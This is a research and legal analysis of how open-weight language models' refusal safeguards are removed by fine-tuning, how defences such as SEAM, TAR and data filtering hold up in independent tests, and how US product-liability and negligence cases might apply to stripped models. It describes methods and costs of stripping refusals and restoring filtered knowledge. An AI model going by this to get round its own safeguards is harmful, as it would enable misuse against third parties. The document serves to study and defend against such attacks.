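The researchers also trained SEAM on half of their categories of harm and attacked it with the other half. The strongest attack gave an undefended model a harmfulness score of 77.5%, while the SEAM model scored zero and lost about half its ability. The weakest attack, however, raised the SEAM model's harmfulness score to 11.7% and left its ability almost intact at 49.7%. Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness exceeds 10% while its ability stays above 30%. By that standard, the weakest attack narrowly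 succeeded.

SEAM's main tests used models with 3 to 8 billion weights, and Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could design fine-tuning that preserves the model's abilities. A more basic limit is that self-destruction ruins only the attacker's own copy. The attacker can download the model again and try something else, losing only the time and money spent on the failed attempt.

### What independent tests found

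People who invent a defence usually choose the attacks they test it against. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built *TamperBench*, a common set of tests, to make defences easier to compare. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights against nine kinds of tampering. Five of these models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct to which other researchers had added defences, including TAR.

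For each model and attack, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the answers complied with dangerous requests and how specific and convincing they were. The limit on lost knowledge matters because a badly damaged model can comply with every request without giving useful answers.

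All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74. Two of the defences held up somewhat better than the rest:

- TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. But the TAR model got only about 18% on the general-knowledge test before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some of that drop came from failing to follow the answer format, and most came from wrong answers.
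- CRL, which builds on circuit breaking, kept its general knowledge. It lowered average harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but made almost no difference to the worst case, which was 0.87.

CRL may therefore be some use to customisers, while doing very little about people who want a stripped model.

Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models, but none reliably withstood the attacks. Two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' general knowledge scores to between 7% and 9% and still left average harmfulness under deliberate attack at 0.70 or more. SDD, which like SEAM tries to make harmful fine-tuning degrade the model, was tested on two models that already had safety or instruction training, and they scored within 0.04 of the same models without a defence. TamperBench did not include SEAM.

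Defences look better in the papers that introduce them partly because those papers use weak attacks. When the researchers limited an attack to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful, a carefully tuned version of a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version they tried had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82. Casper and colleagues describe the same pattern across the field. Inventors often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but the best result in outside tests is resistance to several hundred steps. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also finds that published defences fail against simple attacks.

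Larger models don't seem to resist tampering better. In a preliminary test, a Llama-3 model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93 under one attack, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion. TamperBench has so far covered only safeguards that make a model refuse, so its results provide little evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material.

### Removing dangerous material before training

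O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model would resist tampering better if its training text left out a dangerous subject. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They used all the text for some models and filtered out documents related to biological threats for others.

Their filter had up to two stages. The first searched each document for terms that another language model had compiled from 24,453 relevant scientific documents. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged. In the two-stage version, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to exclude. The stricter version had no classifier and discarded every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training text. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

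The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats, scoring no better than chance on a version of the test that didn't show them the answer options together. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which took around 17 hours on two high-end Nvidia chips. The models resisted substantially throughout, withstanding more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data, which had undone circuit breaking, did not bring the knowledge back.

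This is the strongest published evidence for a tamper-resistant safeguard, but it covers a narrow case. The models were weak for their size because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model answered about half of the proxy questions correctly. The test measured factual knowledge related to biological weapons, not the ability to make them. The filter also removed many harmless biology documents, and standard tests might miss the effects.

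Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so removing them leaves a gap in what the model knows. A tendency to be abusive, or to go along with a harmful request, doesn't depend on rare facts. When O'Brien and colleagues examined models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, they found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that a filter used for OpenAI's gpt-oss models was ineffective, and that filtering narrow scientific topics has also had disappointing results. They regard cybersecurity as an open question because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

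### How filtered knowledge can return

Later training can put the knowledge back. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000-step attack cost about $200, so computing power is a small obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be harder to get. Creating the proxy test's questions and accompanying texts cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not publish the documents their filter removed. But, as with stripped models, only one person has to succeed and share the result.

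Someone can also give the model the missing information along with the question. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but every combination of defences failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstracts.

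How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the document. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could simply read it, so the model may offer little extra help. But a model might explain a paper its user can't follow, or search the web and combine several sources. Human experts search their own subjects better than novices do. The same may be true of models, and if so, filtering would still help when a model has a search tool. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

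### Modular training

Filtering data before training gives the developer a single model without the dangerous knowledge. A developer that also wants a version for vetted virologists must train a second one, which is extremely expensive at the largest scale. Modular training is meant to produce both versions in one run. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited modular training as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

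*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describes adding small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer of a model before training. Each module is assigned to one sensitive subject, such as virology. When the model trains on virology text, it makes predictions using both its general weights and the virology module. This training always updates the module but updates the general weights only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The developer can then delete the module, which removes the knowledge in it.

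In their most realistic test, the researchers trained a model with 800 million weights on general text and four specialised subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language. Deleting modules worked about as well as never training on the subjects and had little effect on general performance. One training run could produce the same set of models that took five runs with filtering.

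The researchers measured performance by comparing each model with a standard one trained on all the data. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on a subject as well as the standard model did 60% of the way through its training. A low score suggests missing knowledge but not total ignorance, since general language skills help with predicting any text.

Labelling errors are a problem for any filter, because nobody can sort the whole web correctly. When the researchers removed the labels from half of the data, models with deleted modules scored 0.60 on the subjects they were supposed to lack, while filtered models scored 0.85. A filtered model learns from unlabelled virology text as it would from any other text, whereas in the modular model much of what that text teaches still seems to collect in the virology module.

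In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the gap between the standard model and the one without the module grew with size. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues caution in a summary of the work that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A regulator worried about what a released model can do should care more about its absolute ability than about the gap.

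The evidence on tampering is much thinner than the evidence for filtering. The deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore by fine-tuning as it was in filtered models, but the attacker in this experiment fine-tuned on only about half a million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used 600 times as many. Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more resources to recover some of the knowledge.

For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the sensitive modules before publishing, because modules that were only switched off would still be in the download. The developer could keep the complete model on its own servers for approved users. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used the method in any production model and may never do so. Some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge to separate, and nobody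 yet knows whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

### What a durability test must state

A safeguard can withstand one attacker and fail against another, so a claim that it is "tamper-resistant" means little until the developer describes the attacker. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) warns that poorly designed tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are, and recommends limiting claims to well-defined threats. The studies above assumed very different attackers:

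| Study | Fine-tuning in the main attacks | How the researchers chose the result |
|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | 500 steps by default | Average over up to 26 attacks |
| Wang and colleagues (SEAM) | 250 steps, 1,000 harmful examples by default | Separate results at several strengths |
| O'Brien and colleagues (filtering) | 10,000 steps, about 300 million tokens | Average over four runs |
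| Roland and colleagues (modular training) | About 0.5 million tokens | Best point in each attack |
| Hossain and colleagues (TamperBench) | Varied by attack | Most harmful of 40 trials per model and attack |

The attacker's budget should be given in money and computing power as well as steps, because many steps can be cheap. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Someone able to run 100 steps can usually run many more for little extra money.

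An attacker's skill covers which methods they know, how many settings they try and whether they understand the safeguard well enough to design around it. Skill also affects how to report the result, because an average over 26 attacks, such as the one for TAR, can hide a few that worked, and a real attacker needs only one. A regulator would therefore want to see the worst result as well as the average, and how capable the model remained in each case.

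The developer should also report how much data the attacker used, how closely it matches the dangerous subject and how hard it would be to obtain. For filtered models, the data may be the most important part of the test, because the attacker has to supply what the model never learned. The test should include an attempt with harmless data, to cover people who customise the model, and one in which the model can consult documents or search the web.

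Time means both the hours an attack takes and how long the claim is supposed to hold. Downloaded weights remain available to attackers for years, but a test before release can use only the methods known at that point. A developer could reasonably claim that a safeguard withstood a particular set of attacks in December 2026, but would have much less basis for promising that it will withstand attacks in 2028.

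The UK AI Security Institute calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

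## Product liability when someone else removed the safety device

For decades, American courts have heard cases about machines that were sold with a safety guard and injured someone after the guard came off. In New York, the maker of a product that was safe when sold is generally not liable if someone else later destroys a safety device, even if the maker could have predicted it, whereas in New Jersey a jury may consider whether the maker should have planned for it. A New York maker can still be liable if it designed the guard to be removable, gave no adequate warning or fitted a guard that broke in ordinary use.

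If courts applied these rules to open-weight models, developers would have a fairly good defence against claims over copies whose guardrails were deliberately removed, but a weaker one when ordinary fine-tuning erodes the model's refusals. The next section discusses whether a model counts as a product at all.

### Defect, warning and cause

Product liability lets a person injured by a defective product recover money from a business that made or sold it. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law that courts can adopt or ignore, divides defects into three kinds. A manufacturing defect is a flaw introduced in making a particular item, such as a cracked bolt. A design defect is a danger in the product's design, so every item has it. The third kind is a failure to give adequate instructions or warnings.

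Manufacturing defects matter least for released models, because every download is an exact copy. Someone harmed by a model stripped of its guardrails would more likely argue that the developer should have made them harder to remove or given a warning.

To decide whether a design is defective, courts weigh the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the product's usefulness and the burden of making it safer. Most also require the plaintiff to identify a reasonable alternative design, available at the time of sale, that would have prevented or reduced the injury.

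The plaintiff must then show that the defect caused the injury. This depends on whether the injury would have happened anyway and whether the link is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible (proximate cause). If a grinder has a badly designed guard and its owner drops the machine on someone's foot, the guard had nothing to do with the injury.

Many of the rulings below concern summary judgment, in which a judge ends a claim without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. A court that refuses to grant a maker summary judgment has decided only that a jury could find the maker liable.

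### A hole in the safety gate

Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a plastic moulding machine closed on his hand in October 1971. The manufacturer, Reed-Prentice, had fitted the machine with a safety gate and an interlock, a switch that kept the machine from running while the gate was open, so operators could reach the moulds only when the moulds were still.

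Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, but the closed gate was in the way. The company cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's Plexiglas window and ran the cord through it. The interlock still registered the gate as closed, so the machine would run even though a hand could get inside.

Reed-Prentice knew about the alteration. Its representatives had seen the same holes in two identical machines shortly before the sale, according to the New York Court of Appeals' *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980). Reed-Prentice wrote a letter complaining about the altered window and refusing to change its design. Robinson's expert described two changes that would have let the buyer make its beads safely, and the jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice.

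The Court of Appeals, New York's highest court, threw out the claims against the manufacturer. It held that a manufacturer is not liable when someone substantially alters the product after it leaves the manufacturer's control and the alteration is the proximate cause of the injury. Lawyers call this the substantial-modification defence.

Judge Abdus-Salaam's opinion in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (2014), from the same court, restates the reasoning. A manufacturer has a duty to sell a product that is safe when it leaves the manufacturer's hands, but not to design one that is "impossible to abuse or one whose safety features may not be circumvented". An employer who defeats a safety device to suit its own production has made its own choice, and the manufacturer isn't responsible for that choice even if the manufacturer foresaw it. A broader duty would make manufacturers liable for practically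 every injury involving their products.

This precedent is about as favourable to a developer as it could be. Someone who fine-tunes the refusals out of a model has deliberately destroyed a key safety feature, and under *Robinson* it makes no difference that the developer expected this. Google's acknowledgment that all open models have this problem would barely weaken its defence against a design claim in New York, since Reed-Prentice knew at least as much about the holes.

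To use this defence, though, the maker must first show that the product was reasonably safe when sold. In *Arcangeli v Global Indus., Inc* (2025), a farmer died after becoming entangled in a second-hand grain auger with a missing guard. The New York Appellate Division held that the manufacturer could not get summary judgment on the defence, because its expert had not adequately shown that the auger met the industry standards in force when it was made.

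Developers may find that condition harder to meet than Reed-Prentice did. Robinson's accident could not have happened with the gate intact, but jailbreaks can get past refusal training even in an unmodified model. If simple techniques defeat a model's safeguards most of the time, as Anthropic's researchers reported of GLM-5.3, a plaintiff could argue that the model was never safe and that removing the safeguards changed little. A developer whose model refused reliably at release would have a much stronger defense, so even the rule that protects developers most gives them a reason to do refusal training well.

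### Guards that are meant to come off

Pablo Lopez was operating a forklift in a warehouse in June 1975 when a large roll of paper fell from a pallet and struck his head, leaving him quadriplegic. The forklift had come with an overhead guard, but other employees had removed it on his employer's instructions. The manufacturer, Clark Equipment, relied on *Robinson*.

In *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1985), the New York Appellate Division nevertheless sent the claim to trial. The guard was easy to remove and the forklift was more versatile without it, so a jury had to decide which uses the manufacturer had intended. The New York Court of Appeals agreed in *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc* (1986), pointing to evidence that the manufacturer had purposely built the forklift to work without the guard.

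In *Khusenov v. Prokraft Inc* (2024), by contrast, some butchers thought the guard on their meat grinder slowed them down. A colleague tried to knock it off with a hammer, then spent 10 to 15 minutes cutting it off with an angle grinder. The machine later crushed an apprentice's hand and arm, and he lost the arm below the elbow. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, ruled for the distributor because there was no evidence that anyone had designed the machine to run without its guard. The order does not bind other courts, but it shows that judges still apply *Robinson*.

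Refusal training has something in common with both guards. Removing it requires altering the weights, because it is not a separate part and no setting turns it off. That is closer to cutting a guard off than to unscrewing it. The speed of removal may not matter much either. The Financial Times stripped refusal training from Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, about as long as the angle grinder took.

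A plaintiff would do better to focus on what the developer meant people to do with the model. Developers publish weights partly so that others can change them, and permissive licences expressly allow it. Reed-Prentice, by contrast, never sold its machine for customers to cut up. Mistral presented the download of Large 4 as a way for organisations to do security work under their own policies, which seems similar to selling a forklift that is more versatile without its guard. A developer that also published a version of the model from before refusal training would find it even harder to deny that it meant people to use the model without refusals.

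The developer could answer that permission to change a model does not include permission to remove its refusals. A policy forbidding removal would support that answer, but Chae and colleagues found that only about a fifth of popular models had any acceptable use policy. Refusal training in an openly licensed model probably falls between the gate and the forklift guard, and after *Lopez* there is a good chance that a New York judge would leave the question to a jury.

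A separate output filter such as Llama Guard is easier to classify, because it is plainly detachable and may even count as an optional extra. The American Association for Justice summarises *Strassburger*, a 2024 New York ruling about a forklift that lacked optional rear-view mirrors. The manufacturer won because the employer knew a great deal about forklifts and knew it could get mirrors, and because the forklift was not unreasonably dangerous without them. A bank that runs a model without the free filter might be in that employer's position, but a hobbyist who has never heard of the filter would not.

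Filtering a model's training data is more like building a machine without the dangerous blade. Someone who teaches the model the missing biology adds a hazard that the developer left out, which would very clearly be a substantial modification.

### The interlock argument

Jose Cepeda, an 18-year-old worker in New Jersey, lost four fingers in April 1968 in a machine that pulled strands of plastic between rollers and chopped them into pellets. Cumberland Engineering had sold the machine in 1956 with a bolted guard whose opening was too narrow for a hand. The guard was off when Cepeda started his shift, and he didn't know who had removed it.

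Workers had to take the guard off to clear jams and clean the machine after a drastic change of colour. Cepeda's engineer testified that an interlock would have cost $25 or $30 and that such devices had existed since the turn of the century. The manufacturer's own safety expert conceded that the machine should have had an interlock if the guard really came off that often. The jury awarded $125,000, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because it thought the manufacturer could expect people to use the guard.

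In *Cepeda v. Cumberland Engineering Company, Inc* (1978), Judge Conford, writing for the New Jersey Supreme Court, rejected that assumption. Under his opinion, juries suppose that the manufacturer knew about the danger and then ask whether a reasonable manufacturer would still have sold the product that way. They can consider how useful the product is, how likely and serious the injuries are, whether a safer substitute would meet the same need, what a fix would cost, and how well users can protect themselves. "Human nature being what it is", the court thought, a jury could infer that someone would sooner or later restart the machine without its guard. The court ordered a new trial on whether Cepeda himself had been careless, because the jury's findings on that issue were inconsistent.

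An interlock for a model would be something in the weights that made a stripped copy useless, or at least harmless. SEAM, which causes harmful fine-tuning to damage a model's general abilities, comes closest to this idea. Cumberland could have bought a proven device for $30, but developers have no comparably reliable way to keep a determined person from removing refusals. A plaintiff would therefore struggle to name a workable alternative design.

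Training-data filtering gives a plaintiff a stronger argument because it costs little and has withstood far more fine-tuning than safeguards added later. But that evidence covers only biological knowledge in fairly small models, so it could help someone injured by a biological weapon but would be of little use to the victim of a phishing campaign. Courts ask which alternatives were available when the maker sold the product, so a better safeguard invented in 2027 would count against models released after that date but not against earlier ones.

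A plaintiff might also argue that the developer could have kept the weights on its own servers, which would preserve its control over guardrails better than any interlock. The developer would reply that a hosted service is a different product, since many people want open weights so that they can run the model privately or change it. Under *Cepeda*, a court considers whether a substitute meets the same need, and the answer differs between a hospital with confidential records and a student who only wants answers to questions. If a court fully accepted the plaintiff's argument, it would be treating open release itself as the defect, at least for models whose dangers outweigh the benefits.

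Frequent removal of the safety device was central to Cepeda's case, and it resulted from ordinary use of the machine. A developer could stress that normal use of a model doesn't require removing its guardrails, but it would have trouble claiming that it didn't expect removal, given how many stripped models are already available to download.

A good safeguard can protect a developer from liability even if the safeguard later fails. In 2020, New York courts ruled for the maker of a meat mixer whose magnetic interlock had been disabled by a change made after the sale. By the same reasoning, a developer that used the best tamper-resistant safeguard available would have a strong defence against claims from the victims of an attacker who broke it.

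### How states differ

Section 2 of the Restatement treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product unreasonably unsafe. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?* (In Compliance Magazine) explains that the official comments also cover foreseeable misuse, alteration and modification. An alteration bears on whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the injury, and how to divide the fault, but it is neither an automatic defence nor a separate ground for suing. This approach is much closer to *Cepeda* than to *Robinson*.

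Courts in some states have openly disagreed with the New York Court of Appeals. A Massachusetts court, in *Fahey v. Rockwell Graphic Systems*, made liability depend on what the maker could reasonably have foreseen, and contrasted that approach with *Robinson* and a similar Missouri decision. In *Brown v. U.S. Stove Co.*, the New Jersey Supreme Court criticised the New York rule for ignoring foreseeability. The Pennsylvania courts declined to adopt the Restatement (Third) in *Tincher* but drew on some of its principles.

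Agreeing on a test doesn't make the results predictable. *In Compliance Magazine* cites cases, collected by the legal scholar David Owen, in which courts treated disabling a machine's safety devices as foreseeable but split over whether a manufacturer should expect young people to rock a soft-drink machine until it falls on them. The removal of a model's refusals seems easier to foresee, because researchers have published on it since 2023 and developers acknowledge it.

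Anyone in the country can download published weights, whereas a tractor dealer can sell mainly in one state. A developer could have strong protection in New York and face a jury trial in New Jersey over the same release. A cautious developer would have to prepare for the New Jersey test, so *Robinson*'s lenient rule would have less influence on how it designed its guardrails.

### Warnings after an alteration

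In 1993, Luis Liriano, a 17-year-old who had recently moved to the United States, caught his hand in a meat grinder a week into his job. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but the guard was removed while his employer owned the machine. The machine carried no warning to use it only with the guard attached. The trial judge dismissed every claim except failure to warn.

In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a failure-to-warn claim can survive even when the substantial-modification defence rules out a design claim. The court saw good reasons not to make manufacturers design against every later change, but thought those reasons were weaker or absent when the only question was whether to warn.

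The federal appeals court then had to decide whether Liriano's evidence was good enough. Hobart argued that a label would have added nothing, since most people know that a meat grinder is dangerous. In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1999), the Second Circuit held that a warning can also tell people about a safer way to do the job. A worker who knows that the blades cut may not know that the machine has a guard and that he can ask for it. The court upheld the verdict. The jury had put 5% of the liability on Hobart and 95% on the employer, and after a retrial Liriano himself bore a third of the fault, so Hobart's share of the total was only about 3%.

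A developer's warning would be most useful to people who customise a model. A law firm that fine-tunes a model on its old contracts may not know that this can weaken refusals, or that adding examples of refusals to the training data preserves some of them. The developer could explain both facts in a short paragraph of documentation. If the weakened assistant later helped someone hurt one of the firm's clients, the client could plausibly argue that a warning would have led the firm to test the model before using it.

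The duty-to-warn argument fails when the user stripped the model on purpose and already knows that the refusals are gone. A person injured with the model's help, however, may never have heard of it. *Arcangeli* describes the duty to warn as covering anyone exposed to a foreseeable and reasonable risk by the lack of a warning, so it does not necessarily exclude strangers. But they would still have to prove that the missing warning made a difference, even though they could not have read it and the attacker would have ignored it.

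Courts disagree about how much proof of causation a plaintiff needs. In *Liriano*, the Second Circuit put the burden on Hobart, because failing to warn about a missing guard tends to cause exactly the injury Liriano suffered. Smith, Gambrell & Russell's *Worker Injured When Moving Conveyor* describes a ruling that required the plaintiff to prove that an adequate warning would have prevented the misuse. According to ALFA International's *What is the "Heeding Presumption" in Products Liability Warnings Cases?*, sixteen US jurisdictions expressly presume, at least in some circumstances, that people would have followed an adequate warning. The others have rejected the presumption or have not settled the question.

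The apprentice in *Khusenov* lost his warning claim because he had used the grinder several times a week and knew it could injure his hand. Customisers usually don't know the danger, because weakened refusals, unlike a missing metal guard, aren't noticeable until someone asks the model for something dangerous.

A maker can also face a claim for failing to act on misuse it learned about after the sale. In Compliance Magazine notes that repeated incidents make the misuse easier to call foreseeable, and that the usual responses are to recall the product, retrofit it or warn customers. A developer can't recall weights, so it would have to rely mainly on warnings. It could update the documentation and contact companies known to use the model, but neither step would reach most of the people who have downloaded it.

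### A shield that broke in ordinary use

In October 2004, 16-year-old Jessica Bowers was helping her stepfather, Gary Hoover, dig holes for a fence with a tractor-powered digger he had borrowed from Peter Smith, a grape farmer. Her jacket caught on a bolt sticking out of the rotating driveline, and the machine severed her right arm above the elbow. A plastic shield had once covered most of that part. It kept breaking as Smith worked in his vineyard, and after about four years he took it off and threw it away. A new one would have cost $40 and taken at most half an hour to fit, but Smith testified that it would only have broken again.

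The companies relied on *Robinson*. The jury awarded $8,811,587.29 and divided the fault as follows:

| Party | Role | Share of fault |
|---|---|---|
| CNH America | Distributor | 35% |
| Alamo/SMC | Manufacturer | 30% |
| Peter Smith | Owner who removed the shield | 30% |
| Gary Hoover | Borrower who was operating the digger | 3% |
| Niagara Frontier Equipment Sales | Retailer | 2% |

The manufacturer and Smith settled during the trial. The distributor and retailer appealed, and New York's highest court ruled against them. As Abdus-Salaam explains, the defence protects makers of safe products, so a plaintiff can defeat it by showing that the safety device was defective when it was sold. Smith's shield no longer protected anyone by the time he took it off, whereas Plastic Jewel had bypassed a working gate.

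Testing was an important part of the evidence. One of the manufacturer's engineers admitted that the shield sometimes touched the ground during field trials, yet the company never tested how much contact the shield could take. The shield's supplier had frozen one and hit it once with a weight, and had once pushed one sideways. The manual told users not to sink the digger too deep but did not warn that contact with the ground could damage the shield.

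Accidental loss of refusals closely resembles this case. Fine-tuning is an ordinary use of an open-weight model, just as drilling is an ordinary use of a digger, and Qi and colleagues showed that it can weaken refusals even when the data are harmless. A developer that knows this and never tests its refusals after harmless fine-tuning is much like a manufacturer that saw its shield hit the ground and did not investigate. The lack of a perfect interlock would be less of an excuse here, because the safeguard would only have to survive normal customisation. Defences such as CRL already offer customisers modest protection.

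The customiser would probably share the blame. Smith bore 30% of the fault because he knew the shield was gone and lent out the digger anyway. A company that fine-tunes a model without testing it afterwards is also careless, but it may not know that anything is missing, so its fault falls somewhere between Smith's and the stepfather's. Adding examples of refusals to its fine-tuning data would preserve only some of the model's refusals, and the court in *Hoover* said that owners should not have to keep replacing a defective safety part, even a cheap one.

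The court said the case might have been different if the companies had shown that the shield was reasonably designed but expected to wear out and need replacing, so it did not require every guard to last as long as the machine. An AI developer could prepare that defence by stating which kinds of fine-tuning it had tested, how much each kind weakened the model's refusals, and when users should test again.

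The one dissenting judge thought the majority had left *Robinson* with little effect. In the judge's view, an intact shield would have prevented the accident, the farmer had ignored large warning labels, and Reed-Prentice had escaped liability in *Robinson* for an alteration it knew about. The judge argued that a defence limited to makers with reasonable designs adds no protection, because a plaintiff already has to show negligence to win a design claim.

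That is a fair criticism when the safety device is arguably flawed. The defence still applies in some cases, however, because the majority kept the rule that foreseeability is irrelevant when someone deliberately destroys a safety device. It considered foreseeability only for the digging that had broken the shield. By the same reasoning, a model's refusals are not defective merely because a deliberate attack removes them, but they might be if they disappear when a law firm trains the model on its contracts.

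### Strangers and unlimited copies

The people injured in these cases were operating the machine or standing beside it, so fault could be shared among a maker who chose the guard, an owner who could have replaced it and sometimes a worker who could have been more careful. Someone attacked with the help of a stripped model had no chance to inspect it or refuse to use it. Two of the factors in *Cepeda*, the user's awareness of the danger and ability to avoid it, do not apply to that victim. The injuries in the machine cases were also physical. Product liability generally does not cover purely financial losses, so many victims of fraud could not bring a product claim.

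Another difficulty is that nobody may ever find the person who stripped a model or the person who used it, which would leave the developer as the only realistic defendant. The jury in *Hoover* could put 30% of the fault on a named farmer, and even then the dissent complained that juries shift blame onto defendants with money.

Copying makes an even bigger difference. The hole in Reed-Prentice's gate endangered people at one factory, and any other company that wanted a hole had to cut its own. But once someone strips a model's guardrails and publishes the result, other people can download it without having to strip the guardrails themselves.

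A court could draw opposite conclusions from the fact that people can copy an altered model for free. Under the balancing in *Cepeda*, more potential victims justify spending more on precautions, including some that would be excessive for a machine in a single plant. But *Robinson* rests on the fear of a duty with no limits, and a developer that had to pay for all the harm from one stranger's upload would risk far more than Reed-Prentice did. The machine cases don't settle which concern should prevail, because none of those courts had to consider a product that could be copied this way.

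No one at Plastic Jewel wanted to hurt Robinson. The company wanted to make beads on a string, and the butchers in *Khusenov* wanted to work faster. But someone who uses a stripped model to plan an attack intends the harm, so a court would have to decide whether that person's crime breaks the causal link to the developer.

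## Negligence when a release enables someone else's misuse

A person injured by someone misusing a model stripped of its guardrails may have no product liability claim if the developer gave the weights away, but a negligence claim doesn't depend on a sale. The plaintiff has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. The developer can offer its guardrails as evidence of care.

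That evidence is fairly strong when the model caused harm as shipped, but much weaker when someone used a copy stripped of its guardrails and the developer knew how easy they were to remove. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on harm from a stripped model, so the best guides are older cases about other dangerous things.

### Whether a free release is the sale of a product

Under the Restatement (Third), product liability applies to businesses that sell or otherwise distribute products. Reed-Prentice plainly sold a product, but a developer that publishes weights can dispute both that it is such a business and that weights are a product.

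*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) notes that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. A company that provides a service must still take reasonable care, but the special rules for products don't apply to it. According to Futurism, technology companies generally prefer that courts treat their creations as services, like electricity, rather than as products, like frying pans. A Missouri appeals court treated Lyft's app as a product in 2025. A California trial court had decided in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them continue.

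*Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) was the first major injury suit over a chatbot built on a large language model. A mother sued the company behind Character.AI after her son's suicide, and the federal trial court in Florida held that the chatbot was a product. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, Camille Carlton called the ruling a "tidal shift" for developers. That may be too optimistic, because one trial judge made the ruling early in the case, and an appeals court is unlikely to review it since the companies agreed to settle in January 2026. A developer that publishes only weights could also argue that a file of numbers is less like a product than a finished app is.

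The second requirement is commercial distribution. The Restatement includes businesses that give products away to promote those products or some other commercial activity. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks that a free release made for commercial advantage arguably counts. For example, a company might release free weights to bring customers to a paid service. Mistral lets people download Large 4 for free but restricts who may sell hosting of it, so a plaintiff could easily find a commercial motive. A university that publishes a model purely for research almost certainly falls outside the rule.

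Courts could close that gap by ignoring motive, but everyone in a defective product's chain of distribution can be liable for it, so a hobbyist who built a free app on a free model could then be liable along with the developer. Ramakrishnan finds the hobbyist's liability much harder to justify.

Even where product liability applies, it can fail to protect people who never used the product. In some states, a design is defective if the product is less safe than its consumers would expect. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) describes how the family of Adam Raine, a California teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, makes this argument against OpenAI. Raine was a consumer of the product, but the plaintiff in *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998) was the victim of a bomb that someone else had made from fertiliser. A federal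 appeals court rejected the claim because the fertiliser was no less safe than a farmer would expect. Someone who downloads a stripped model also gets what they expected, so this test does not help the person they attack.

### Duty and the anthrax case

To win a negligence claim, a plaintiff must first show that the developer owed a duty of care. Under section 7 of the Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes one.

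Judges can make exceptions for whole categories of cases. Car dealers, for example, don't have to check that customers have driving licences. A developer could argue that it deserves a similar exception because millions of people use its model lawfully and it can't screen them. Negligence law also rarely covers purely financial loss or emotional distress, so many fraud victims would face the same difficulty as in a product claim.

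*United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the anthrax attacks of 2001, is a helpful precedent for plaintiffs. The Florida Supreme Court held that an organisation that possessed anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan cites the case when discussing developers that fail to protect their weights from thieves. Courts sometimes refuse to recognise a duty to prevent other people's crimes, but he observes that they often recognise one when a thief takes something dangerous and the harm is both highly foreseeable and especially severe.

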